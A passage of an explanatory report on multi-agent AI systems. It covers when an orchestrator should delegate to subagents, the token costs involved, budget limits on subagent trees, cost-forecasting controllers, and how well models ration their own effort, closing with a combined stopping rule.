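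An orchestrator has to guess where the bridges are before the run. On the everyday tasks, scores relative to token use depended more on avoiding false bridges than on finding all the real ones, so an orchestrator that is unsure whether two parts are separate should probably keep them together. In one command-line task, the agents had to build the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. The subagent building the program never learned how the simulator arranged its memory. It kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the subagent testing it kept asking for another build. Neither could end the loop because the missing fact was in a part of the run that neither had seen.

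### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, and decides from their findings whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents could divide up the companies, whereas the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

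Some of that gain came from using more tokens. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the comparison doesn't show how a single agent would have done with as many tokens. Anthropic says the task has to be valuable enough to justify the tokens. If a single agent's run costs $2 and token prices are the same, the multi-agent run costs about $7.50 and has to produce a result worth at least $5.50 more than the single agent's.

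The early versions that started 50 subagents for a simple query also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that the agents were poor at judging how much effort a task deserved, so Anthropic put rules for this into the prompt. According to *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, they were:

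- one subagent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a fact
- two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison
- more than ten subagents, with divided roles, for complex research

These rules set a budget based on the type of question, before the orchestrator has learned anything from the search. They are crude, but following them requires much less judgement than estimating the value of each subagent. Willison also quotes Anthropic as saying that starting three to five subagents in parallel, each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

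Anthropic considered most coding a poorer fit because fewer of its parts can run in parallel, and Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Anthropic's 2026 guide to Claude Code recommends subagents for tasks that involve exploring ten or more files or have at least three independent pieces. It advises against them for quick fixes, edits to the same file, and work in which each step needs the full output of the one before. According to AI Tech Publishing's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems*, another Anthropic guide reports that multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as comparable single agents in tests.

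### How well models judge it

Few current models can reliably tell which tasks to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office and research tasks, such as preparing a presentation from a survey of papers. Each task had an ideal delegation plan, written by the researchers, which called for subagents in 89 tasks. In the other 77, the main agent was efficient enough alone.

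OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 92% of the tasks that called for it and 93.5% of those that didn't, so whether a task called for delegation made essentially no difference to its choice. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, delegated on 91% and 65%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 was more selective, at 61% and 30%. MiniMax-M3 rarely delegated, at 20% and 9%.

Being able to delegate raised the cost per task for almost every model, by between 10 cents and $4.20. GPT-5.6-Sol had the largest increase and solved fewer tasks than it did alone. Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.00 more per task and its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, or about $10 for each additional success. Kimi-K3 gained the same 10.2 points, cost 40 cents less per task, and delegated on only about a third of the tasks.

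Ding and colleagues designed the benchmark's ideal plans to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading out of the main agent's context. They didn't weigh the result against the price, so "unnecessary" in this benchmark doesn't quite mean "not worth the cost". When they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the ideal plans, it followed them closely and solved about as many tasks as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, it took about 13% fewer successive steps but cost about 3.2 times as much. In this test, then, even near-perfect delegation was worthwhile only for a user who values speed highly.

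The comparison is also noisy. In almost half of the 625 cases where the result was better with the option to delegate, the main agent had done all the work itself. But in more than half of the cases where a task went from success to failure, a subagent's error carried over into the final result.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were weak at merging results. It tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, with another model scoring how well each one divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Combining the results consistently got the lowest scores, and the weaker models did especially badly at it. Higher spending went with better results on mathematics and on downloading batches of files, but not reliably on five of the other six kinds of problem. Kimi-K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most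 time with a moderate number. Because the orchestrators weren't allowed to solve anything themselves, *SwarmBench* can't show whether they should have delegated.

One way to improve these decisions is to include the cost in the goal. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, have the orchestrator maximise

E[success − λ × cost]

where success is 1 or 0 and λ is the price of a unit of cost. If λ is 0.05 per dollar, a subagent that costs $1 is worth starting only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The orchestrator has just two actions, which are to delegate a subtask or to finish with an answer. For each subtask it chooses the subagent's instructions, context, tools and model. Because it sees each result before choosing again, it can stop when the latest findings are good enough.

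A separate model reads the records of earlier runs, including their success and cost, and rewrites the orchestrator's instructions. The orchestrator itself never calculates the value of the next subagent. The rewritten instructions raised the success rate on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, by about three percentage points and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Much of the aim was to choose a suitable model for each subtask, so the result is more informative about using cheaper subagents than about using fewer.

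### When subagents start subagents

An orchestrator's estimate of what a subagent costs can be badly wrong if the subagent may start others. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process. Suppose each agent starts *m* others on average. The first agent leads to *m* agents at the next level, *m*² at the one after, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

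if *m* is below 1. At *m* = 0.8 the expected total is 5 agents, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At *m* = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value. A slight increase in how readily each agent delegates can therefore multiply the bill, even though no single agent behaves very differently.

The number of agents can also vary widely around the average from run to run. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of starting two others and otherwise starts none, so *m* is 0.8. In 60% of runs the first agent works alone, but a few runs grow to dozens of agents. If the chance rises to 60%, *m* is 1.2, and one run in three never stops growing. A developer who tested this second system a few times might see only small runs and conclude that it was safe.

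By default, Codex forbids subagents from starting their own subagents, which ends the growth after one level. Another remedy is a shared budget, where a parent funds its children from what it has left. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the whole tree then stays within the first agent's budget. An agent without children can't spend more than its own allowance. If each child's part of the tree stays within that child's allowance, and the parent's own spending plus those allowances fits within the parent's budget, then the parent's part does too. The same argument applies at each level up to the first agent. The limit also covers retries and changes of plan, because they draw on the same budget.

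A shared budget also limits the number of agents, as long as each one has a minimum cost. If the budget is $5 and every agent costs at least 10 cents, there can be at most 50 agents, whatever *m* is. Without a minimum, agents could keep dividing the money into smaller amounts and the tree could grow forever. If each child received a new $5 instead of a share, the first agent and the 155 subagents in the earlier example would have $780 to spend in total.

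The $5 limit doesn't make every subagent within it worthwhile. An orchestrator can still waste all of it on near-duplicate subagents, or give most of it to the first one and have too little left when a better use appears. But the limit does make the tradeoff visible, because money given to one subagent is no longer available to the others.

Some agent software already works this way. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts a child's allowance of tokens, tool calls or dollars from the parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget by delegating, but the developers fixed this. *L3M* (2026) treats the allowance as a loan. It rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left and returns the loan to the parent when the child retires.

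Returning money is harder when agents run on different machines. Suppose a parent lends a child $1, hears nothing and assumes the child has failed. The parent takes the dollar back and lends it to a replacement. If the first child was only slow, both children spend the same dollar. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that keeping allowances within the parent's budget doesn't prevent this. Under its rule, money never becomes available again just because time has passed. The system has to find out what the child spent and settle the account, or write the money off.

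## Should a fixed limit, an outside controller or the model itself decide?

Every agent that runs unattended needs a fixed limit, because only a fixed limit caps spending when all the estimates are wrong. Within that limit, a separate program that monitors the run tends to judge better than the model when to stop, provided the program has learned from similar runs. The model has the most information about its task, but in experiments so far it has used that information poorly when allocating its tokens.

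### What current products limit

The simplest limit is a maximum number of turns. A run built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for programming agents, ends with an error if it exceeds its turn limit. Anthropic's kit has optional limits on turns and on dollars, and its documentation recommends a budget for any agent in production. An agent that reaches the turn limit returns an error and no final answer, so the developer has to allow one more turn than the work needs. If a message is waiting when the agent reaches the limit, the turn count restarts for that message, but the dollar total keeps accumulating until the user clears the conversation.

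Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time, all off by default. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, describes a cap for agents hosted by Anthropic. Reaching the cap pauses the session instead of ending it, and the developer can then raise, lower or remove the cap. Avilla gives two examples of what happens without one: a research task drifts into fetching another hundred pages, and a coding agent retries an unreliable test until morning.

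Other settings limit the tree of subagents. The table shows the defaults for Codex (in mid-2026), Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. These defaults come from OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| Program | Levels of subagents | How many at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 open threads |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 per session |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children per agent |

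OpenClaw's two settings alone would permit 3,905 subagents at once, though it has other limits. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a session. If each takes ten minutes, running 20 at a time comes to 960 over an eight-hour night. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, reports that a single run can delegate to up to a thousand copies. A dollar cap that covers subagents limits the total. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude Code refuses to start new subagents and stops those running in the background.

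Two further settings influence the model without limiting the run. The first, effort, controls how much the model reasons in each reply, but an agent at low effort can still take any number of turns. For Codex, OpenAI recommends high effort for complex logic and edge cases, medium for most agents, and low for simple tasks where speed matters. The second, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, is a token allowance for the whole run, shown to the model as a running countdown so that it can wrap up in time. The allowance is only advisory, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, warns that a task budget "does not enforce a hard cap".

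### What a fixed limit gets wrong

A fixed limit is useful because it needs no forecast or training data and doesn't rely on the model to stop itself. If it covers every path that can repeat, which many limits don't, it also sets the maximum computation a run can use before the run starts.

A limit is also the same for every task it applies to. *TokenCast*, a study of cost forecasting discussed below, replayed 288 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 on real software issues under different token limits. A limit of 234,000 tokens let half of the runs reach their recorded end. It cut off the other half, which used about 61% of all the tokens. A limit of 604,000 let 90% finish, but it would also let an agent stuck on a 100,000-token task use six times what the task should need.

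No single limit avoids both problems, but a limit does less harm if the work done so far is kept. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the program labels its output as partial, and the main agent can resume the subagent. Avilla's pause similarly lets the developer look at a difficult task before abandoning it.

The unit of a fixed limit also affects how well it controls spending. Each tool call makes the model reread its context, so two runs with equally long contexts can have very different bills. Park and colleagues found that among runs of similar length in tokens, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. A limit on context size therefore controls spending poorly, because it ignores the number of tool calls. A limit on turns ignores the growing context, which makes late turns cost more than early ones. A dollar limit accounts for both, but spending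 can still exceed it, since every subagent running when the limit is reached may spend a little more before it stops. If 20 of them each finish a 12-cent step, the overshoot is $2.40.

### Forecasting the bill

An outside controller can stop a run early if it predicts that the run won't finish within its budget. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a program that forecasts how many tokens a run will use and updates the forecast after every model call.

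The program divides a run into segments and describes each one by three numbers: the calls it contains (*n*), how much it lengthens the context (*g*), and the tokens it uses beyond rereading its starting context on every call (*b*). If segment B follows segment A, the combined segment has

*n* = *n*_A + *n*_B

*g* = *g*_A + *g*_B

*b* = *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B × *g*_A

The last term counts the tokens A adds to the context once for each call in B, because every call rereads them. Suppose A starts with 10,000 tokens of context, makes 3 calls, uses 36,000 tokens and leaves the context 4,000 tokens longer. Then *b*_A is 36,000 − 3 × 10,000 = 6,000. B starts at 14,000 tokens, makes 5 calls and uses 80,000, so *b*_B is 80,000 − 5 × 14,000 = 10,000. For A and B together, *b* is 6,000 + 10,000 + 5 × 4,000 = 36,000, and the total is 8 × 10,000 + 36,000 = 116,000 tokens, which equals 36,000 + 80,000.

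Sets of decision trees predict these numbers for the rest of the run from features such as the length of the last request, the items left on the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested the trees on 11,712 recorded runs by six models. They compared the trees' forecasts with those of several other methods, including Bai and colleagues' method, in which the model predicts its own consumption.

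Before a run starts, the program has little advantage. On software issues with GPT-5.4, its average error was 144,000 tokens, or 30% of average consumption, compared with 152,000 for the model's own forecast. Across all models and tasks, the best rival method was slightly better than the program before a run. The program's advantage over the model grows during the run. When predicting how many tokens remained after each call, the program was off by 80,000 and the model by 126,000.

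The model was also overconfident. The ranges it gave before the run were supposed to contain the true figure 90% of the time but did so only 53% of the time, compared with 82% for the program's ranges.

In the replay, the controller added the tokens already used to the forecast of what remained and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget. Ouyang and colleagues tuned it to let as many runs finish as a fixed limit would. At a budget of 234,000 tokens, the average run used 141,000 tokens, compared with 191,000 under the fixed limit. Over seven budgets, the controller saved an average of 21.3%, from 35% at the tightest budget to 8% at the loosest. With the model's own forecasts, the same procedure used more tokens than a fixed limit and let fewer runs finish. Asking the model for a forecast after every call took about 166,000 tokens per run, more than the work itself. The program's forecasts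 took 33 milliseconds per run.

"Finish" here means that the run reached its recorded end, whether or not the agent had fixed the issue. The controller saves tokens by stopping runs that use many tokens sooner, and some of those runs may be on the hard tasks that the user most wants done. Its stopping rule accounts for the tokens a run uses but not for what the agent could gain by continuing.

### How errors in the estimate become runaway runs

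Controllers that estimate the gain, such as GainCtrl, or stop at a fixed score have saved more than this on benchmarks. They need records of similar runs, and somebody has to decide what an improvement is worth. Their estimates must also be accurate, because a rule that continues whenever the estimated gain exceeds the cost will never stop if the estimate stays too high.

The harm an error does depends on whether it persists. Suppose a controller checks a run at ten checkpoints, and its estimates of the net value of continuing have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Continuing has a true net value of 1 point at every checkpoint in some runs, and −1 point at every checkpoint in hopeless ones.

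If the errors are independent, runaway runs are rare. The controller wrongly continues a hopeless run 16% of the time at each checkpoint, so the run lasts only about 0.2 periods too long on average. The errors affect good runs much more, because the controller can stop a hopeless run at the next checkpoint but can't restart a good run it has stopped. The chance that a good run passes all ten checkpoints is 0.84^10, or about 18%.

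Suppose the controller makes the same error throughout a run, perhaps because this kind of task is new to it. Then it does not stop 84% of the good runs, but it also lets 16% of the hopeless ones continue until they hit a hard limit.

A simple remedy for independent errors is to have the controller stop a run only after two unfavourable estimates in a row. With this rule, 82% of the good runs survive, and a hopeless run lasts about 1.4 periods longer. The rule doesn't help with a persistent error, because the second estimate repeats the mistake in the first. The run's own record can expose a persistent error. If the controller has estimated a 30% chance of success in each of ten successive periods and all ten have failed, either the estimates are wrong or the run has been very unlucky, since correct estimates would give ten failures only a 2.8% chance.

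An estimator that is right on average can also keep an agent running too long. Suppose the agent has ten possible next steps, each of which would lose 1 point, and it takes whichever has the highest estimate. With the same independent errors, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them looks worthwhile. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. An agent that can always think of ten more things to try will keep finding one that looks worthwhile. Requiring the estimated net gain to be above zero by some margin reduces the problem, as does estimating the gain from continuing the run as a whole instead of from its most attractive next step.

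### When the model changes

A controller learns how one model behaves, and some of what it learns stops being true when the developer switches models. For example, a controller trained on AgentStop's coding runs would learn to stop by step 60, because none of those runs succeeded later. If the next model can recover at step 80, the controller will stop runs that would have succeeded. The new model may also repeat itself less when it is stuck, which would remove a signal the controller relied on.

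Ouyang and colleagues measured some of these losses for cost forecasts. On a model the forecasting program had never seen, its forecasts for single calls were slightly worse than always guessing that model's median. Training on 20 tasks from the new model made them only 5% better than that guess. The program also did worse when the software around the model changed. Its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 75% of the error from guessing the median when it was trained and tested on the same agent software, and 96% when it was tested on different agent software.

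On unfamiliar kinds of task, the program's error in predicting the remaining tokens was 47% higher than the model's own. With 20 examples of the new kind, the program's error was 15% lower than the model's. The model's own forecast may therefore be better for a developer's first few tasks of a new type.

Some controllers transfer reasonably well. The Fail-Fast monitor kept most of its savings on a second model. *TokenCast* also worked fairly well on longer tasks than it had trained on, with errors at most 8% higher than on a random selection. But real work may differ from the training data more than those tasks did. Park and colleagues' benchmark runs averaged between 8 and 72 steps, depending on the benchmark and model, while two collections of real sessions averaged 84 and 87. It seems sensible to replay a controller on recorded runs from each new model before trusting it, and to rely on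 the hard limit until then.

### How well models ration their own effort

The case for letting the model decide is that it can use information that controllers of this kind do not. Its context may include the user's plan to give a demonstration at noon, or an error message that means the agent lacks a password and no retry can help. This approach also needs no training runs for a new kind of task, and when the developer replaces the model, the new one can make the stopping decisions itself.

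Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested part of this judgement with mathematics exams. Each model saw 5, 10 or 20 questions at once, marked with their point values, and had a single token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them. The goal was to maximise the total score, so a good strategy was to start with the questions that offered the most points per token. The study covered seven models, including previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

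The models mostly worked through the questions in printed order and ran short of tokens before the end. With 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, where −1 would mean that each question always got fewer tokens than the one before. The correlation between point value and tokens was 0.11 with 20 questions and zero with five. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23% of the questions in the long exams.

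To check whether the models had picked the right questions, Fan and colleagues also had each model attempt every question separately with a generous token budget, which showed how many tokens the question needed and whether the model could solve it at all. In ten-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped with the best choices no more than a random selection would have. About 32% of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even with the generous budget.

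Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions but didn't lead them to favor the more valuable ones. In the 20-question exams, the smaller models' coverage rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between a question's value and the tokens used on it fell from 0.16 to 0.08. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still began with the first question and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

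A fixed limit for each question worked better on long exams. Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with solving each question separately under an equal share of the tokens. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves. With 20 questions, all seven models scored lower when they did this, by 5 points on average. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of other questions, so poor rationing doesn't explain the whole difference.

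Five of the seven models are small or old, and none used tools, so the strongest current agents may well do better. A running countdown like the one in Anthropic's task budgets might also help a model detect when it is using too many tokens. But even when these models spread their tokens more evenly, they did not account for what the questions were worth.

Another experiment, in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the difficulty lies, at least for small models. A model sees a series of labelled examples that mostly follow a simple rule. The few exceptions may be noise or a sign of a more complicated rule. The model can pay to have the more complicated rules considered, and whether it should depends on the price and on how many predictions are left to make.

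Given only the examples, language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the same choice every time, even where their own predictions had shifted towards the complicated rule. When Li and colleagues told three models that reasoned at length how much paying would gain per round, the models gave roughly the right weight to the gain, the price and the number of rounds left. Without that figure, only one of the three finished its reasoning, and it didn't estimate the gain. If larger models have the same weakness, a controller could help by giving the model an estimate of the gain.

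### A combined rule

Each option makes up for a weakness in the others, so the rule below combines them. It is based on the methods described so far, but it is not a published algorithm.

```
before the run:
    set hard limits on money, time and number of agents,
        shared by the agent and all its subagents
    hold back enough to write up the result
    best = nothing

at each checkpoint:
    if the current result passes a trusted check and beats best:
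        best = current result
    if a hard limit is reached:
        stop and return best
    for several possible amounts of further work:
        net = estimated gain over best - estimated cost
    if the estimates are unreliable and the stakes are high:
        pause and ask a person
    else if no amount has net above zero:
        stop and return best, or report that nothing worked
    else:
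        continue to the next checkpoint
```

The agent saves its result before it checks the limit, so reaching the limit never discards the latest improvement. It considers asking a person before it acts on the estimates, since a bad estimate could otherwise end or prolong the run before anyone has looked. It also considers several amounts of further work, which avoids the myopic rule's early stopping. The model's own assessment can be one input to the estimated gain, particularly when the model has found an obstacle that the controller can't recognise.

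Estimates are unreliable when the model is new, when the task is unlike those the controller learned from, or when the gains it predicted earlier in the run haven't appeared. Whether the agent should then ask a person depends on what a wrong decision could lose. Suppose answering takes $5 worth of the person's time. If the run has $3 left and the user could do without the result, asking isn't worthwhile, and the agent can follow the doubtful estimate until the limit ends the run. If stopping too early might lose a $500 repair, the agent should ask.

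Some of these parts are supported by evidence, but nobody has tested the whole. Hard limits work by construction wherever they cover every loop and subagent. Saving the best result worked in the tests of GainCtrl and of the self-refinement threshold, both of which had reliable scores to compare. The estimates of gain and of the work required have done well in replays, but only separately. GainCtrl leaves out how much work a gain would need, and *TokenCast* leaves out whether the run will succeed. Combining the estimates could go wrong if the same thing throws both off. For example, if a run falsely appears to be nearly finished, the estimated gain would be too high and the estimated work too low, and both errors would favour continuing.

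Handing over to a person has the least evidence behind it. Avilla's pause shows that a product can do it. The experiments on asking for help covered tasks that were blocked or ambiguous from the start, not runs whose estimates had become unreliable. Replaying recorded runs can't provide the missing evidence, because a recording doesn't contain the answer a person would have given.
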